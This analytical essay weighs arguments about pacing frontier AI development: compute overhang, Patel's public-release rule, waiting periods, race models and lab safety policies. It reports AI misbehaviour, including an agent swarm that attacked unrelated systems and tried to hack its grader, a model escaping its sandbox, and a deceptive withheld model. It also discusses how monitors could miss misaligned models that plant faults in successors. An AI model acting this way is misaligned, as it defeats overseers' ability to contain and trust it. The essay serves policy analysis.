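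If frontier models need less computing power than outsiders thought, a pause is also harder to police. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. A commenter replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest may have used more. The difficulty of policing a long pause is a better reason to worry about it than the stock of chips, since more people could break the pause the longer it lasts.

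### OpenAI's pursuit of more chips

Fear of a computing overhang is a reason to do research early, but also a reason not to increase the supply of chips. In 2024, Altman was trying to raise money for an expansion of chip manufacturing that people discussing it put at $7 trillion. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argued that this contradicted his case for speed. A later addition to the post says that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. The Yudkowsky and Soares website says the deals showed Altman's overhang argument to be a hollow excuse.

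The best defence of Altman in that discussion is that chips are dangerous when they sit idle. If every new chip goes straight into AI work, developers see the effects as they scale up, and no stockpile builds up that could be put to use all at once. One commenter, who had worked on AI chips, added that specialised chips may not suit a future superintelligence's design. The 2026 shortage fits this defence, because there was no stockpile of unused chips.

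But whoever controls a chip can reassign it even when it is in use. A company that discovers a much better algorithm can take chips away from its customers and use them to train a new model or run many copies of it. Altman said he wanted AGI soon because there would be less spare computing power to fuel a fast takeoff, but a programme to build more chips raises the amount available at any given date. Although his plans are consistent with avoiding idle chips, they are hard to reconcile with the argument he gave.

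Pachocki offers a simpler explanation. Around 2017, OpenAI concluded that progress came from scale, and it sought much more computing power than it had planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI would do. This argument is about falling behind. It doesn't make the overhang argument false, but worry about an overhang evidently did not determine how many chips OpenAI tried to get.

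### Did an early warning work?

A 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and the company Hugging Face was a rough test of the fire alarm argument. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him the industry had to slow down, this incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. A limited accident therefore helped change the mind of someone in a position to act, and Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn.

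The warning came late, however. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. That is much closer to Alexander's five months than to his five years. It is also unclear whether faster progress would ever lengthen the time between the warning and the danger, because it brings both forward.

The public can also become alarmed without an accident. When Bing's chatbot threatened its users in 2023, people laughed it off. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) dates the moment when AI safety "hit the big time" to the week in September 2026 when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon's post had 170 million views. The Hugging Face incident may have made people more willing to listen, but a researcher could have resigned in public without anyone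 first building a more dangerous model.

### Was 2023 too early to slow down?

In the same essay, Amodei defended the industry's earlier haste. He wrote that pausing AI, an idea that went back at least to a 2023 open letter, "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, since the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. By 2026, he wrote, models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

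This is very close to the race argument, with 2026 as the year to start using the lead. Good evidence supports part of it. Researchers could hardly have studied how agents behave in swarms, or how models act when they recognise a test, before models could do these things. A short pause in training in 2023 might also have achieved little if companies had kept buying chips and caught up afterwards.

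Others thought in 2023 that there was already plenty to do. In comments on a draft of Altman's 2023 statement, Soares told him that if progress in capabilities stopped then, there would be "many years' worth of alignment work" to catch up on, for example in understanding what goes on inside models (Soares, 2023, *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*). Some of this research has to happen in sequence, because each question depends on earlier results. Hiring ten times as many people would not get ten years of such work done in one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. On that view, a more informative year of research in 2026 does not make up for a year lost in 2023.

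The case for having time early is even stronger for law and institutions, because preparing them doesn't require a powerful model to study. In the 2023 debate around the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant wanted governments to start monitoring computing power at once and to make clear that existing laws applied to AI. These steps didn't require a pause, but they needed time before the danger arrived. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

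Amodei's own plan for 2026 includes a lot of this kind of work. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, setting common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He acknowledges that some of the coordination is legally difficult without government support and that other countries' compliance will be hard to verify. He cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent for the evaluators, and governments could have begun adapting that practice to AI labs in 2023.

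## Models kept from the public but used inside the company

Internal deployment, a company's use of its own model, can go on for months before a public release, or without one. Staff may have the model write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Withholding the model stops outsiders from misusing it but doesn't fix the model's own faults, which matter most when it helps build the next model.

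A lab training a new model can have an existing one write practice problems, grade the answers, filter the data and code the safety tests. If the existing model grades flattering answers too highly, the new one learns to flatter. Staff may miss the fault because the model that caused it also helped write the tests. A model with aims of its own could plant such faults deliberately.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to improve the next generation of AI. In a passage that Lifland quotes from the November essay, Amodei describes it as a broad range of activities. At the mundane end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years at Anthropic and other companies. At the other extreme, models would build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let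 it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a misaligned model deployed internally could escape human control through its work on AI research. It also warned that a company could gather enormous power without anyone outside noticing, even if its model did exactly as it was told.

### Accidents at OpenAI before release

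Amodei wrote that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", with agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident as a sign of growing risk, along with early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

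OpenAI's August plans included securing its research environments, but about a month later a research model got limited internet access, which led to the pause of 20 September to 1 October. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI's monitors did catch this model, whereas the company had taken several days to notice the Hugging Face intrusion. By November, OpenAI was running frontier training without live internet access and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

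Both accidents happened in research and testing, before the company put the models to regular work. Withholding the models from the public could not have prevented them. A rule about when a lab may use a new model to build its successor would not have prevented them either. Preventing them would have taken better containment, which a lab needs even for a model it never intends to use.

### How far ahead the internal models are

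The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one can be measured in months or in capability. Gaps of several months are not new. OpenAI, for example, finished the first phase of GPT-4's training in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. But the faster progress is, the larger the gap in capability for the same number of months. If progress doubles in speed, a four-month gap contains as much progress as an eight-month gap did before.

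The main evidence for faster progress at Anthropic is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

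The published part of METR's case relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low. It is therefore clearer that growth sped up than by how much.

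Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no other change of pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to maintain.

Releasing every model immediately would still leave the company with an advantage over the public, because it can use the same model more heavily. In *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) compares a 36-hour research run in a lab, which used 31 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), with the roughly 3 million that a $200-a-month subscriber could use in the same time.

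### Patel's proposal

On 2 December 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, was amending an idea of Amodei's, a waiting period before a new model may help with such research. His argument has four steps:

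1. If a company can't trust a model with the public, it can't trust the model to build the next one, which is far more dangerous.
2. The problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor, so release demands no extra safety work.
3. Left alone, companies will release models later and later, or stop releasing their best ones.
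4. The law should therefore make public use a condition of using a model for this research.

Patel says that withholding a model from the public while having it build the next one is like deciding a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. He expects the rule to help researchers improve alignment, alert the public and governments, stop one company from gathering too much power, and weaken the race between labs. Companies could still build their filters and monitors before release, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research.

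His third step is to forecast companies' incentives. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help the lab's own research, such as legal checks, arrangements with cloud providers and training the model to make slides. If new models start to replace whole groups of workers, each release might also provoke the government. Meanwhile, the company that reaches superintelligence first could earn far more than it does from today's customers.

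*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Patel supports this with a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. In the letter, the fund puts Anthropic's own share of all Claude use at about a third, compared with under a tenth from January to June. The fund also estimates that training, experiments and internal use of Claude together take up more than 70% of the company's computing power.

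These figures suggest that research now matters a great deal to Anthropic, but customers still matter too. They help pay for the chips, and OpenAI soon followed the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra with another public model. The gap between internal and public models can also widen for a good reason, such as safety. Eadicicco (2026) describes Anthropic's pause in general releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The public falls further behind with every week of such a pause unless internal use stops as well.

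### Is a model that is unsafe to release also unsafe to use?

The second step in Patel's argument is that a model safe enough to build its successor would also be safe enough for the public. The two uses share some dangers, but not all.

| Danger | In public release | In building the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use the model for crime or terrorism | Serious | Small, unless someone steals the model |
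| Rivals train their own models on its outputs (distillation) | Hard to prevent | Largely absent |
| The model deceives people or exceeds its instructions | Harm depends on what each user lets it control | Harm can reach the lab's own code, computers and safeguards |
| Faults pass to the next model | Indirect, through data from conversations | Direct |
| A few people gain great power | Wider access reduces it | Secrecy increases it |

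A model that does whatever it is told would help a terrorist as readily as a student, so a lab could not let the public use it. The lab might still reasonably let vetted staff use it for research on isolated computers, which is a counterexample to the subset claim. This would be no more inconsistent than a hospital keeping drugs that it would never hand out in the street.

Patel could reply that if a stranger can get a model to break its rules, so might another AI agent, or a piece of text the model reads during its research. He also argues that monitors too weak to catch a user making a bioweapon could hardly catch rogue agents inside a data centre. That weakness is some evidence against internal monitors, but monitoring the public is a different job. A public monitor has to assess the intentions of millions of strangers quickly, without blocking too many honest biologists. Inside the lab,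 the company knows who its staff are and can stop a job for a day to investigate, though the model may have a lot of information about how the monitor works.

The first step of Patel's argument holds when a company withholds a model because it distrusts the model, but not when it distrusts the users. A model as dishonest as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra should not be used to build its successor, even if the company trusts the public. The same objection doesn't apply to an honest model withheld because users could misuse its information about viruses.

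This distinction also affects how to read Axios's 24 November report about staff who fear their companies' unreleased models. According to Parekh's summary, the report draws on more than two dozen sources and says many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable models can be safely released. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others questioned whether to train them at all. Internal use is a coherent answer if the staff mainly fear what users would do, but the wrong one if they fear what the models would do. Patel describes the worry as a mixture of both, since determined users might get past a model's refusals and monitors might not notice dangerous behaviour.

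Another problem with Patel's rule is that the public can get a different model from the one the lab uses. He would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable, its public counterpart, was on sale. If Fable refused to do AI research, 90 days of public use would test almost everything except the activity that worries him most. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found the essay very convincing, also doubted that a trouble-free public period would show that a model could safely build its successor.

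The rule would also give a company eager to start the 90 days a new reason to declare its filters good enough for release. The company might offer the model at a price almost nobody would pay, so the law would have to define what counts as public use.

### Could outside inspectors do the same job?

Inspectors could examine a model and the lab's use of it without giving the model to criminals or rivals. METR tried this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on training, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

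METR's inspectors learned things that no customer could have. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

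However, Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public report to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR, though they no longer have to trust Anthropic alone. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

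Ordinary outside testing is much less thorough. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to test the model's capabilities. Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then approved, and METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have continuing access, roughly like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. By late November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

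A few people who can see how a lab trains its models may do more to improve alignment than millions who can only talk to the finished model. Inspectors can also warn governments. But they can't give ordinary people experience with a model, which is part of how society adapts, and they don't distribute the power that comes from having it. They also can't stop a company that ignores them unless they or the government have the authority to do so. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. Lifland agrees but expects disputes over the decisions because the science of assessing these risks is still weak.

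### Waiting periods

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei, the company's CEO, proposes that the law require a longer wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes a stricter rule. A developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights, and could then use that version of the model only for safety testing until the waiting period ended.

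| Remedy | What the company may not do meanwhile | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | Use the new model for capabilities research | 14 days after training |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it |
| annawang's proposal | Use the new model for anything except safety testing | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
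| Patel's amendment | Use the model to build its successor | Until 90 days after public release |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing, unless combined with another rule | Continuous |

Anthropic's version lets staff use the new model from the first day for work that doesn't count as capabilities research. That boundary may be hard to enforce, since the same software can speed up both a safety experiment and a training run.

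In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is almost speechless at how short a 14-day wait is. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. Even if all capabilities research stopped during each wait, six waits would total only 84 days.

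Research doesn't stop, though, because the lab carries on with its previous model. A 14-day wait sets the lab back a little over two days if the new model would make research 20% faster, and seven days if it would double the speed. A waiting period therefore slows a lab most when each model is a large improvement on the last.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the total effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, calculated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same forecasting model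 and would share its errors. All of them are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

A wait can still be useful if someone uses it to examine the model. A fourteen-day wait contains ten business days, the same time METR had for its five tasks with Opus 5.5. METR's deeper study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, about as long as Amodei's proposed period. But a wait that ends on a fixed date lets the company go ahead even if the evaluators have found something alarming. annawang mentions an alternative, a wait that lasts until the developer meets some condition. For a model that has deceived its own makers, that condition should be evidence that they have corrected the fault, which ninety days on public sale would not provide. If the company worries only about what strangers would do with the model, the evaluators could clear it for internal research while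 the public waits for better filters.

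## The argument that less careful rivals would take the lead

Companies often answer calls to slow down by pointing to the time a lab would lose during a waiting period. They argue that if one company stopped, its rivals, which take fewer precautions, would carry on and build the strongest models. On this view, a careful company should stay at the front, where it can influence how others build AI, and save its lead so that it can slow down during the most dangerous period.

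This argument justifies a company in continuing only if its rivals would continue whatever it did, and would be less careful. The company's lead must also change what happens, either because the company reaches the most dangerous systems first or because others copy its precautions. And the company must eventually use that lead to work on safety.

A commenter on the LessWrong post by StanislavKrym gave illustrative odds of about 80% that things go right if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if another company does. Stopping alone would then be a bad choice, but Anthropic can't be sure of building it first. If it has a one-in-three chance, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and the hurry lowers that chance by more than seven percentage points, the world would be safer without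 Anthropic in the race.

### An argument every company can make

The argument predates most of the companies that use it. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, believing that a company that built AI carefully could lower the risk for everyone, though each new company also added to the competition.

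If three labs each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, yet the argument gives all three a reason to hurry. One may be right, but its confidence is poor evidence of that, since the other two are just as confident. Outsiders need to see it do something that a careless company would be unwilling to do. A lab that sincerely fears its rivals should also welcome a rule that slows everyone down equally, because the rule would remove its reason to hurry.

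### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

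A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.4, both know this, and e is 0.5. A wants to be as safe as it can without tempting B to overtake it. If A chooses safety s, B can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.3. Winning is then worth about s − 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.5 × s. The two are equal when s is 0.6. If A were any safer, B would cut its safety and overtake, so A chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

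In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| A's lead over B | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

A lead does leave room for safety, as the labs say, but halving the enmity between teams does as much good as doubling the lead, and it doesn't require anyone to hurry. Adding a team raises the risk. If the teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, know the results and have the highest enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 75% with three. A company that joins a race to make it safer therefore has to offset the risk it adds by joining.

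All the teams in the calculation have the same values and differ only in capability, so it doesn't test whether some companies are more careful than others. Their capabilities are fixed from the start, so a team can't build a lead or provoke its rivals by hurrying. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't watch the others, respond to them or make agreements with them. Armstrong and colleagues mention refinements they left out, such as uncertainty about capabilities and different levels of enmity between teams.

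### When slowing down can pay

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as such a dilemma and objects that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. A recent model shows how much such reactions can matter.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time while the stronger firm's AI is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. The firms care only about profit. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Safety advances at speed g, measured as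 a fraction of a firm's top speed. Racing means developing at top speed, and pacing means keeping level with the safety threshold.

A pattern of behaviour is stable if neither firm can gain by departing from it on its own. Which patterns are stable depends on λ, a single hazard rate that measures how dangerous racing is.

| Danger from racing | What is stable |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
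| λ between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

One of the paper's examples uses λ = 0.9 and sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. For firms that start level with each other and with the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 to each and racing about 0.34, so both would prefer to pace. But a firm that slows down for a while against a rival that never does ends up slightly worse off than if it had raced. Each firm does best by matching the choice it expects the other to make.

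In this middle range, the belief that rivals will never slow down can be self-fulfilling. A lab that repeats it in public gives its rivals a reason to race, and their racing then seems to confirm it. Above that range the argument is weaker still, because even a firm that cares only about profit gains by slowing down when its rival always races.

Models differ on whether fear of a shared catastrophe leads companies to hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it restrains nobody, because the catastrophe cancels out when each side compares moving first with moving second. The results depend on whether a company's restraint lowers the danger it faces itself. Holding back makes it no safer if a rival will cause the same disaster anyway, but somewhat safer if the rival is behind and needs time to catch up.

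The two approaches also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take fewer risks when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams in the example above, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead with an internal model before its rival notices. In their analysis, firms can respond to what they see, so each gains less from cheating if the other would find out quickly. Real labs can also respond, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's newer result. Outside evaluators could therefore help sustain pacing by making labs' progress visible to rivals, as well as checking safety.

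### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with a rule that binds every lab. The paper considers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three labs race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that best serves the labs' joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts.

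The difference is large because a racing lab bears only a third of the extra danger that its speed creates for the three labs, but gets all of the benefit of arriving sooner, including a better chance of winning the market. Under a common rule, no lab gains on the others, so most of the reason to hurry disappears.

When one lab slows down alone, Gan finds that its rivals slow down only partly, and the danger falls much less than it would under the common rule. This supports the labs' claim that acting alone achieves little, but it doesn't justify going at full speed in the meantime, because even a small reduction in danger is better than an increase. A voluntary pledge to go at the common speed would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

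### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Two of the labs have built the argument into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed;
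- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause is narrower than the general fear of falling behind. It applies to a release that has already happened, which outsiders can check, and does not cover what a rival might do next year. The reasoning behind it is also sound, within limits. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from another company's model, one more source adds less harm than the first did.

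But this reasoning applies to misuse much better than to a model's own faults. A rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's model more honest, or safer to leave in charge of a customer's computers. The public also has to rely on OpenAI's assessment that the overall risk would hardly rise.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on an invented scale and a rival releases a similar model at 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still keep its promise. If a third developer then released at 20, OpenAI could drop to 25. Only the condition about overall risk could stop this decline, and it is weak if OpenAI judges each reduction separately, because each may add little risk while together they add a lot.

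### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. The policy required important safeguards for training and launching new models, so if Anthropic could not put them in place, it would have to pause, whatever its rivals did.

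On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a third version that ended this commitment. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from more ambitious measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances.

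Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so the results were a weak argument for others to act. Governments had moved slowly and had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Finally, one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

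None of these reasons is enough by itself to justify going on. If a company can't make a product safe enough by its own standard, it normally doesn't build the product. Anthropic completes the case in the policy by warning that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It presents this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all the labs took a precaution, but no lab can solve the problem by taking it alone.

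Anthropic did keep a narrower promise. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that it would delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which only the leader can take extra precautions without losing the race. But when the top labs are a few months apart, each can say that it isn't clearly ahead, so none has to wait. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would also stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

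Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm. A related criticism is that public goals may not push Anthropic as hard as binding requirements did. The company's own review supports this. In it, Anthropic lists as one of the old policy's successes that binding requirements pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025.

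The change also affects what rivals expect. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a believable promise to slow down can help make pacing stable, and withdrawing it makes racing more likely. In Anthropic's defence, a promise helps only if others believe it, and the company admitted the problem before it reached the higher thresholds. It could have redefined them to be easy to meet, but it said that would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

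### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023

Anthropic gave up a possible lead in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and, by its own account, used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. Google was also keeping its best chatbot largely away from the public when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022.

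Other companies then hurried to release their own chatbots. Google treated ChatGPT as an emergency and announced Bard in early February 2023, with an advertisement that contained a factual error about a space telescope. Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot a day later. Anthropic released Claude in March, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic said it had begun to offer Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

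This is good evidence that rivals don't always wait, but equally good evidence that a release can start a race. Developers could already pay to use models closely related to the one behind ChatGPT, so the release added little to what AI could do. But investors and competitors learned from ChatGPT's popularity how large the market was. They would probably have learned this eventually from more capable models, but one company's decision to launch set the timing and created the sense of emergency.

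Anthropic's restraint may have done nothing to prevent the competition it was meant to avoid. At best it delayed the rush by six to eight months, and only if an early Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had helped persuade OpenAI to launch its own within weeks. If so, OpenAI reacted to a product that hadn't been released. A company that withholds a model in secret can't reassure its rivals, since they don't know whether it is holding back or about to launch.

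If Amodei was right that nobody could have made good use of a slowdown in 2023, the months that Anthropic gained in 2022 must have been worth even less, apart from any value in delaying the race itself.

Anthropic gave up first place when it withheld a release in 2022, but by April 2026 its Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyberattack tests. This recovery shows that a lab can let a rival launch first without permanently losing its influence. It doesn't show that a lab could safely stop research for as long, because Anthropic kept training models while it withheld the release.

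### The leaders agree to slow down

By autumn 2026, Amodei thought it was time to use the lead. Under the plan in the September essay, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access regardless of what its rivals did, but limiting the pace of progress would require other labs and governments to cooperate. Amodei now cited the fear of rivals, previously a reason to keep going, as a reason for everyone to slow down together.

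The essay appeared on the morning of Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour, that Altman agreed in the afternoon that the labs needed to pace frontier development, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct by evening. Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the lab formerly called xAI, had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

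After that day, the leaders of these four labs could no longer simply assume that the others would refuse to slow down, but each could still wait for someone else to start. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their call would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that the labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China all discouraged it.

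The legal obstacle to coordination that Amodei mentioned is presumably antitrust law, which limits what rivals may agree on. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, since a company may lawfully slow down on its own, even though an agreement with competitors to restrict what they produce might be illegal.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, covers controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up.

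### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a company can improve its rivals by example, and calls this the "race to the top". In the November essay, Amodei explains that when a company shows a responsible practice is possible, market forces push others to copy it. Anthropic asks new recruits who chose it because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei denies in the essay that the "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

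There is evidence that AI companies copy one another's precautions, at least when these are not too burdensome. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and, according to ABC News, said that OpenAI would do the same.

But even if labs copied one another's precautions in a race to the top, most of the danger that comes from speed could remain. Gan calculates what would happen if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The labs would respond by putting 75% into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% under a common limit on speed.

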